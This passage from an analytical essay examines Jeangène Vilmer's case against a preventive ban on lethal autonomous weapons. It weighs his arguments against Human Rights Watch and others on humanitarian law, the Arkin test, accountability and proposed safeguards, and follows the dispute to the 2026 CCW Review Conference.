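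In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), Schwarz and Renic defend the objection in principle against the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller. Heller had argued in a 2023 article, much as Jeangène Vilmer did, that humans decide what kinds of target a machine will attack. He compared this to "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot into an area without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic reply that such soldiers still understand what it means to kill someone and can take responsibility for it. This is a real difference between soldiers and machines, but it is less clear that it matters to the person under fire.

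### Whether a machine could obey the law

Jeangène Vilmer considers the most important objection about effects to be that lethal autonomous weapons systems could never comply with international humanitarian law. He says roboticists exaggerate their ability to turn law into algorithms, because they reduce it to commands such as "if it's a civilian, do not fire". Such commands leave out civilians who have joined the fighting and soldiers who are out of action, both of whom are hard to identify. Proportionality is even harder to turn into an algorithm, because it has to be judged case by case.

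Human Rights Watch agrees under contention 1. It says that to tell a fighter from a civilian, a soldier may have to judge intentions from tone of voice, facial expression or body language. A programmer could not foresee every situation that calls for a judgement of proportionality, and even a machine that could estimate both the harm and the advantage would have to weigh one against the other. That weighing is partly an ethical judgement, as two of the critics Human Rights Watch quotes acknowledge.

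Human Rights Watch thinks it highly unlikely that machines will ever have the necessary judgement. Jeangène Vilmer is less consistent. He writes that a machine "simply could not comprehend" the evaluation, but soon afterwards that no one can say LAWS will never be capable of complying. The passage that appears only in French adds to the inconsistency, because there he doubts that the weapons could ever comply without constant human help.

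Jeangène Vilmer may have been thinking mainly of existing technology, since he wrote in 2016 that what seems difficult today might become possible tomorrow. But the French passage is explicitly about the future. The two statements are easier to reconcile if a machine only has to behave as well as someone who understands the law, without understanding it itself. He proposes a test of whether a machine behaves that well.

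### The Arkin test

Jeangène Vilmer argues that LAWS need not be perfect, since humans aren't either. If soldiers always obeyed IHL, there would be no war crimes. He quotes Sassòli's remark that a system should recognise the wounded "not like God would do, but like a human being would".

The ethicist George Lucas calls this standard the Arkin test, after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. It adapts the Turing test, in which a machine has to behave indistinguishably from a human. To pass the Arkin test, a weapon must demonstrably respect the laws of war at least as well as a human would in similar circumstances. Jeangène Vilmer suggests that testers could start by showing a system videos of people, asking it to identify what they are doing, and comparing its answers with those of humans.

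A weapon that passes may be deployed, and Jeangène Vilmer thinks there could even be a duty to deploy it. He follows Lucas, who draws on what the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser calls the principle of unnecessary risk. In a justified war, commanders must minimise the risks to their own soldiers. If a machine can replace or assist soldiers without reducing compliance with the law, leaving them in danger is unnecessary and therefore wrong.

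The principle gives only limited support to autonomous weapons. Strawser argued in a 2010 article for a duty to employ "uninhabited vehicles", which include remotely piloted drones. Human Rights Watch points out that such drones already keep soldiers out of danger while a human decides whether to fire. So the principle favours autonomy only where remote control won't work, for example underwater or when the enemy is jamming communications. It also applies only to a justified war, and governments on both sides usually believe that their own war is justified.

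### What the test leaves undecided

Suppose that soldiers and a machine each meet 1,000 people whom it would be illegal to shoot: 900 civilians and 100 fighters who are trying to surrender. The invented figures below show how many of these people each would shoot.

| | Civilians (900) | Surrendering fighters (100) | Total (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 45 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Machine | 18 (2%) | 12 (12%) | 30 (3%) |

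The machine wrongly shoots 20 fewer people in total, but more than twice as many of those who are surrendering. Whether it passes the Arkin test depends on what "similar circumstances" means. It passes if the phrase refers to the whole mission, but fails if surrenders count as a separate circumstance. IHL protects each surrendering fighter individually, so an army can't excuse shooting one by pointing to the civilians it spared.

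The total also depends on how many people are surrendering. If half of the 1,000 were, the machine would wrongly shoot 70 people, while the soldiers would still wrongly shoot 50. At these error rates, the machine does worse than the soldiers once more than 30% of the people are surrendering. It could therefore do better than the soldiers at the start of a battle but worse at the end, when the losing side gives up.

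The test doesn't specify which humans to compare a weapon with, and a weapon might do better than frightened conscripts but worse than a well-trained unit. It is also unclear what would count as a demonstration. Schwarz and Renic found that some of Heller's evidence for accurate machine vision came from companies selling it. One figure, of nearly 95%, was from a promotional video for a product that detects concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Such results are weak evidence of how a system would perform on a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to deceive it.

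The test may work for distinction, since testers can often establish afterwards whether a man in a video was surrendering. They cannot establish in the same way whether ten civilian deaths were excessive, and even the reasonable commanders whose judgement sets the standard would disagree. Jeangène Vilmer considers proportionality harder to program than distinction, but he does not explain how the test would work for it.

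### Fear, revenge and compassion

Defenders of LAWS argue that machines would commit fewer war crimes because they have no emotions. A machine has no instinct of self-preservation that could drive it to use excessive force, and it feels no fear, hatred or desire for revenge. Jeangène Vilmer adds that it would have no reason to conceal information. A machine in a human unit might even restrain the soldiers by recording their actions and reporting violations to their superiors.

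Jeangène Vilmer recognises that the argument "goes both ways". Soldiers can also feel compassion, have a natural inhibition against killing and may disobey a criminal order, whereas a machine would carry it out. A commander could use LAWS for revenge, or someone could program them to commit war crimes. As with drones, he does not accept possible misuse as a reason to ban them, and he cites Hugo Grotius, who observed in 1625 that pirates sail the seas and thieves wear swords.

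Under contention 7, Human Rights Watch accepts that a machine's freedom from fear and anger has some merit, but gives more weight to the loss of soldiers' reluctance to kill. It cites research suggesting that many soldiers resist killing even when their own lives are at stake. Most of these studies concern enemy combatants, and Docherty and her colleagues assume that soldiers are even more reluctant to kill civilians. They also warn that LAWS would suit a leader who wanted to attack his own people, because even hardened troops may eventually refuse to do so.

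Replacing soldiers with machines would reduce the crimes that soldiers commit out of fear or revenge, which their commanders may not want, but it would increase the danger of crimes that commanders order, which soldiers' compassion and disobedience can prevent. The net effect therefore depends largely on who is giving the orders. Grotius's comparison leaves this out, because a sword does not make a ruler less dependent on his soldiers' consent.

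Having a human involved doesn't guarantee compassion either. Schwarz and Renic cite a report that a person using Project Maven, an American military AI program, could approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

### Who would be responsible

Jeangène Vilmer acknowledges that LAWS would make it harder, but not impossible, to establish responsibility for unlawful deaths. He lists the state that deployed the weapon, its inventor, the programmer, the contractor and the commander as parties who could be held responsible.

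Human Rights Watch explains under contention 3 why most of those involved could escape liability. A commander who did not order or foresee an unlawful attack would not be directly guilty of it, and neither would a programmer. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes, but a machine has no criminal intent, so there may be no crime to answer for. Victims who sued would face the immunity of governments and, in the United States, of many military contractors. People who deliberately used LAWS to commit a crime would still be liable, so the gap in liability is mainly in cases where the weapon does something nobody intended.

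Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, denies that there is a gap. He argues that the weapon is responsible for what it does if it is a genuine agent, and that otherwise the people who designed and used it are responsible. He worries that talk of a gap encourages those people to think they bear no responsibility. But his argument is about moral responsibility, whereas Human Rights Watch is mostly concerned with the law. A designer may deserve blame for a death without having committed a punishable offence. Jeangène Vilmer lists people a court might consider, but he does not show that it could convict any of them.

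### Whether war would become easier to start

Opponents also fear that governments will go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die. Some NGOs imagine a government avoiding a vote in parliament by sending an army of robots. Jeangène Vilmer replies that robots will assist soldiers on certain missions rather than replace them on every mission.

This does not answer the objection, since casualties could fall a long way without robots replacing everyone. It is also hard to reconcile with the duty to deploy, which depends on the machines making war safer for their own side's soldiers. As those soldiers become safer, one of the main restraints on their government weakens.

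He gave a better answer in 2016, writing that the effect "remains to be proved" because a war would still carry economic and strategic risks. He added that the worry is not specific to LAWS. Remotely piloted drones also let a government fight without risking its pilots, and Human Rights Watch was not asking to ban them.

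## Safeguards instead of a ban

Jeangène Vilmer argues against a preventive ban in only a few paragraphs of the essay, starting from the fact that LAWS have not yet harmed anyone.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

Campaigners often cite the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which banned anti-personnel mines, as proof that pressure from civil society can lead to a ban. Jeangène Vilmer replies that mines had killed civilians on a huge scale, which showed that they violated the rule of distinction, whereas nobody has yet seen LAWS in operation. He quotes Sassòli's conclusion that "a prohibition cannot be based on IHL".

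Jeangène Vilmer's response to the landmine comparison misses the campaigners' point. Under contention 16, Human Rights Watch uses landmines to show that a ban is achievable, since opponents of the treaties on mines and cluster munitions had also said that one would never be possible. Jeangène Vilmer is asking whether a ban is justified, and the closer precedent for that question is the preventive ban on blinding lasers. He concedes that, given this precedent, a preventive ban on LAWS would be "unusual but not a unique measure", but he never explains why states could prohibit blinding lasers without a record of casualties and should not do the same with LAWS.

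He could have argued that states could judge blinding lasers in advance because they cause the same injury wherever an army uses them, while the harm from LAWS would depend on the software, the target and the place. Sauer's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016) supports a ban but argues that the comparison is also limited because LAWS have more military value than blinding lasers and draw on commercial research into AI and robotics. Those differences make a ban harder to negotiate but no less justified. The laser precedent shows that states can ban a weapon before it has victims, but it gives little reason to expect the major military powers to agree to a ban on LAWS.

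### Precaution on both sides

Some supporters of a ban accept that LAWS have no track record and appeal instead to the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a serious danger is no excuse for failing to prevent it. Under contention 13, Human Rights Watch borrows the wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment and finds all three of its conditions met: a threat of serious or irreversible damage, scientific uncertainty, and preventive measures at a reasonable cost. It also argues for acting early because few governments will give up a weapon once they have invested heavily in it and their rivals have it.

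Jeangène Vilmer replies that defenders of LAWS can appeal to precaution too, arguing that if the weapons would spare civilians, it is dangerous not to develop them. Since nobody can confirm or refute either side's prediction, he finds "insufficient justification for a prohibition".

His reply confuses the duty of precaution in IHL, which requires an attacker to take care in a particular strike, with the precautionary principle, which guides governments on technologies they don't yet understand. But he has found a gap in the campaigners' reasoning, because Human Rights Watch counts the cost of negotiating and implementing a treaty but not the civilian lives that a more accurate weapon might have saved.

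Uncertainty doesn't necessarily favour permission, because a mistaken ban would be easier to reverse. States could amend the treaty or leave it, but to reverse permission they would have to recover the weapons from every army and armed group that had acquired them. This is a good reason to act early, unless the weapons would save many lives in the meantime, which nobody had shown.

### Whether a ban would work

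Jeangène Vilmer also thinks a ban could backfire if states ignored it. The French text also raises the problems of non-signatories, armed groups and verification.

Human Rights Watch replies that most states have complied with earlier bans, and that the stigma of a banned weapon influences even governments outside the treaty. Under contention 9, it adds that a treaty could prohibit development and production, whereas IHL mainly deals with use. That partly answers the point about armed groups, which could more easily acquire a weapon that states had already developed. But Sauer thinks such groups could also build autonomous weapons themselves, since much of the hardware and software has civilian uses.

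Verification is a more serious difficulty, because Sauer notes that full autonomy may require only "flipping a software switch". Human Rights Watch argues under contention 11 that a ban is easier to enforce than regulation, because monitors need not ask whether each use complied with the rules. That is true of mines, but with LAWS monitors would still have to investigate each attack to find out whether a human had chosen the target. Jeangène Vilmer's alternative is even harder to verify, because monitors would also have to establish where the weapon was operating and what it was aimed at.

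His last objection is that a ban could hold back civilian technology. Under contention 15, Human Rights Watch says the ban would cover only research that was explicitly intended for LAWS or could serve no other purpose, so it would not affect self-driving cars. In 2016 Jeangène Vilmer raised the opposite worry, that civilian progress in AI might give militaries the technology anyway and make a ban ineffective. The first objection applies to a broad ban, which might hinder civilian research, and the second to a narrow ban, which would let armies adapt the results of that research.

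### The safeguards and the tank in the playground

Jeangène Vilmer's first safeguard is existing law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. He concludes that a weapon that could not comply with international humanitarian law would never enter service, and adds that no army would want one that killed too many civilians.

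In 2016, Human Rights Watch knew of fewer than 30 states with a procedure for such reviews. Under contention 10, it notes that no international body checks the results, and that it knew of no state that had abandoned a weapon for failing a review. Jeangène Vilmer reported in *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* that all states except China and India accepted the need for reviews. But he also quoted an ICRC commentary saying that reviewers assess the normal use a state expects and need not foresee every misuse. A navy could therefore approve a weapon for the open sea and later use it in a crowded harbour.

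Jeangène Vilmer's evidence that armies restrain themselves is mixed. He says they have already withdrawn "more autonomous" weapons from populated areas, and cites SWORDS, an armed ground robot that went to Iraq in 2007 and was later retired for dangerous behaviour. Yet he notes in a footnote that an operator controlled its fire. The Brimstone missile is a better example, because Britain wanted a laser-guided version for Afghanistan that let a person choose the target.

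The remaining safeguards restrict how armies use the weapons. Jeangène Vilmer himself raises the hardest case, a tank or an anti-aircraft battery in a school playground.

**Targets that are military "by nature".** This safeguard would let LAWS attack only objects that IHL treats as military by nature, such as tanks and bases, and not those that become military through their location, purpose or use. An ambulance, for instance, can lose its protection if fighters misuse it, but LAWS still could not attack it. The weapons would need to recognise a tank but would not need to tell civilians from combatants. The rule would not prevent an attack on a tank in a playground, but Jeangène Vilmer answers that controlling where the weapon operates is enough.

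Jeangène Vilmer would confine LAWS to places with few civilians, such as the sea, the air and space. In 2016 he added deserts and explicitly ruled out cities. He calls it a "sophism" to ban weapons because they can't distinguish civilians from combatants if they are used only where they don't need to.

The logic is sound, but it depends on armies keeping to the limits. Under contention 2, Human Rights Watch recalls that supporters of cluster munitions used to defend them with the example of a lawful strike on a military target in an empty desert. Armies then used the weapons widely in populated areas, including in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The example counts most against voluntary limits, because no treaty at the time confined cluster munitions to deserts. A binding rule might have worked better, but even with one, a column of refugees could pass close to a tank in the desert after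 the weapon's launch.

**Ranked targets.** Programmers can rank a weapon's targets by importance. Lockheed Martin's Low Cost Autonomous Attack System could identify both a T-72 tank and a 9K33 surface-to-air missile but attack only the missile. Ranking makes a strike more likely to bring the definite military advantage that IHL requires. Ranking would spare the playground only if tanks were low on the list, and an enemy can park a missile launcher there too.

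**Programmed doubt.** The weapon would stop and consult its commander when it encountered something unforeseen. This could save the children, but only if the weapon recognised the playground as a reason for doubt. That would require it to understand its surroundings, which the first restriction was supposed to make unnecessary. Jeangène Vilmer admits that an enemy could stage unexpected situations to paralyse the weapons. He adds that this would not necessarily count as perfidy, the unlawful trick of attacking an enemy after falsely claiming protection under IHL. Worse, if playgrounds reliably caused doubt, the enemy would have another reason to park tanks in them.

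A **human veto** would let someone call off the strike. This is the surest protection for the playground, but only if that person is supervising the weapon and can communicate with it.

### The code of conduct

In 2016 Jeangène Vilmer turned these ideas into a proposal for a non-binding "Geneva Document". His model was the Montreux Document of 2008, which sets out legal obligations and good practices for states that deal with private military and security companies. He had first suggested the parallel in a paper for the French foreign ministry's policy planning staff in July 2014. The new list omitted ranked targets but kept the other restrictions on use, and it added four conditions:

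- limit how long and where each weapon operates
- record what it does
- train the people who launch and command it in IHL
- use it only when humans cannot make the decision themselves, for example because there is too little time

A time limit would help with the refugees, since fewer civilians can wander into the area during a short mission. But none of the conditions limits the number of weapons, and the same article describes "swarms", many LAWS acting together to overwhelm an enemy, as the greatest security challenge then conceivable.

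Human Rights Watch thinks non-binding rules are highly unlikely to restrain governments under the pressure of war. Jeangène Vilmer called a code "certainly insufficient", but he considered a ban, and arms control more generally, "illusory". Sauer expected that a code would mostly stress existing law and weapons reviews.

In 2019, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons endorsed eleven guiding principles, which affirm that international humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons systems and that humans remain responsible for them. The principles do not restrict the weapons to particular targets or places. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI in 2023, but participation is voluntary, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

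### The forecast and the votes

Jeangène Vilmer also predicted in 2016 that the new group of governmental experts would not produce a moratorium, and that fewer states would be likely to join the supporters of a ban. None of the fourteen states then in favour could build LAWS alone, and he expected others to turn against a ban as they acquired the technology.

He was right about the moratorium. His second prediction is harder to judge, because much of the debate has moved from a total ban to a treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for a treaty by 2026. Support for legally binding rules has grown far beyond fourteen states, to about 100 countries by November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate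 'killer robots' by 2028*.

Support in the UN General Assembly is wider but weaker. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, and a second a year later with 166. The first asked Guterres to collect governments' views and the second led to consultations, so a state could vote for both without committing itself to a treaty. Support was still close to that level in October 2026, according to the headline of Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

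### How close the treaty proposals are to his safeguards

The ICRC set out an influential version of the mixed approach in May 2021. Much of it resembles Jeangène Vilmer's list.

| | Jeangène Vilmer, 2015–16 | ICRC, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Objects that are military by nature | For example, only such objects; a ban on targeting people |
| Places | Sea, air, space or desert, but not cities | For example, only where there are no civilians |
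| Each operation | Limits on time and location | Limits on time, area and scale |
| Human role | Can deactivate the weapon | Supervises, and can intervene in time |
| Unpredictable weapons | Armies will not use them | A ban |
| Legal force | Non-binding | Binding |

The two are even closer on targets than they look. Jeangène Vilmer's first restriction on use, that LAWS may attack only objects that are military by nature, rules out attacking people directly, though an attack on a tank would still kill its crew. If this restriction were binding, it would be a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. The biggest remaining difference is whether states should be legally bound.

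France has also moved towards the mixed approach. In 2016 it called any preventive prohibition "premature". In July 2022 it joined Germany and five other European states in proposing to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other autonomous weapons. The French ethics committee had made a similar distinction in its 2021 opinion. The joint proposal would require less of France than the ICRC's, because France had already said that its forces had no use for weapons beyond their commanders' control. It is less clear how hard France pressed for binding rules in 2026.

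### The 2026 Review Conference

The governmental experts' mandate ended in 2026, and the CCW's Review Conference that November had to decide what came next. ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. In September the experts had agreed on a text defining the weapons. According to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an AFP report, the head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Brazil, Ireland and Norway were leading the effort to start negotiations.

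*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres asked the conference for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". A clear majority at first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was scaled back in closed meetings. Løvold favours a treaty, but the Reuters report gives the same outcome.

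By Friday 20 November the protocol had become a "framework protocol", and overnight it became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. States agreed to work on an instrument by 2028, again by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding.

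Jeangène Vilmer correctly expected powerful states to resist a ban. He offered restrictions as the realistic alternative, but Russia would not accept a reference to restrictions, even in a text that left open whether they would be legally binding.

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate elsewhere, as states did over landmines and cluster munitions after CCW talks failed to ban them. The General Assembly can adopt decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no single country could block a treaty there. In 2016 Jeangène Vilmer urged France to guard against such "leakage" from Geneva. A treaty made elsewhere could be stricter than anything CCW members would agree to, but it would bind only the states that joined. Russia, the United States and Israel would probably stay out, and SIPRI warns that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect.
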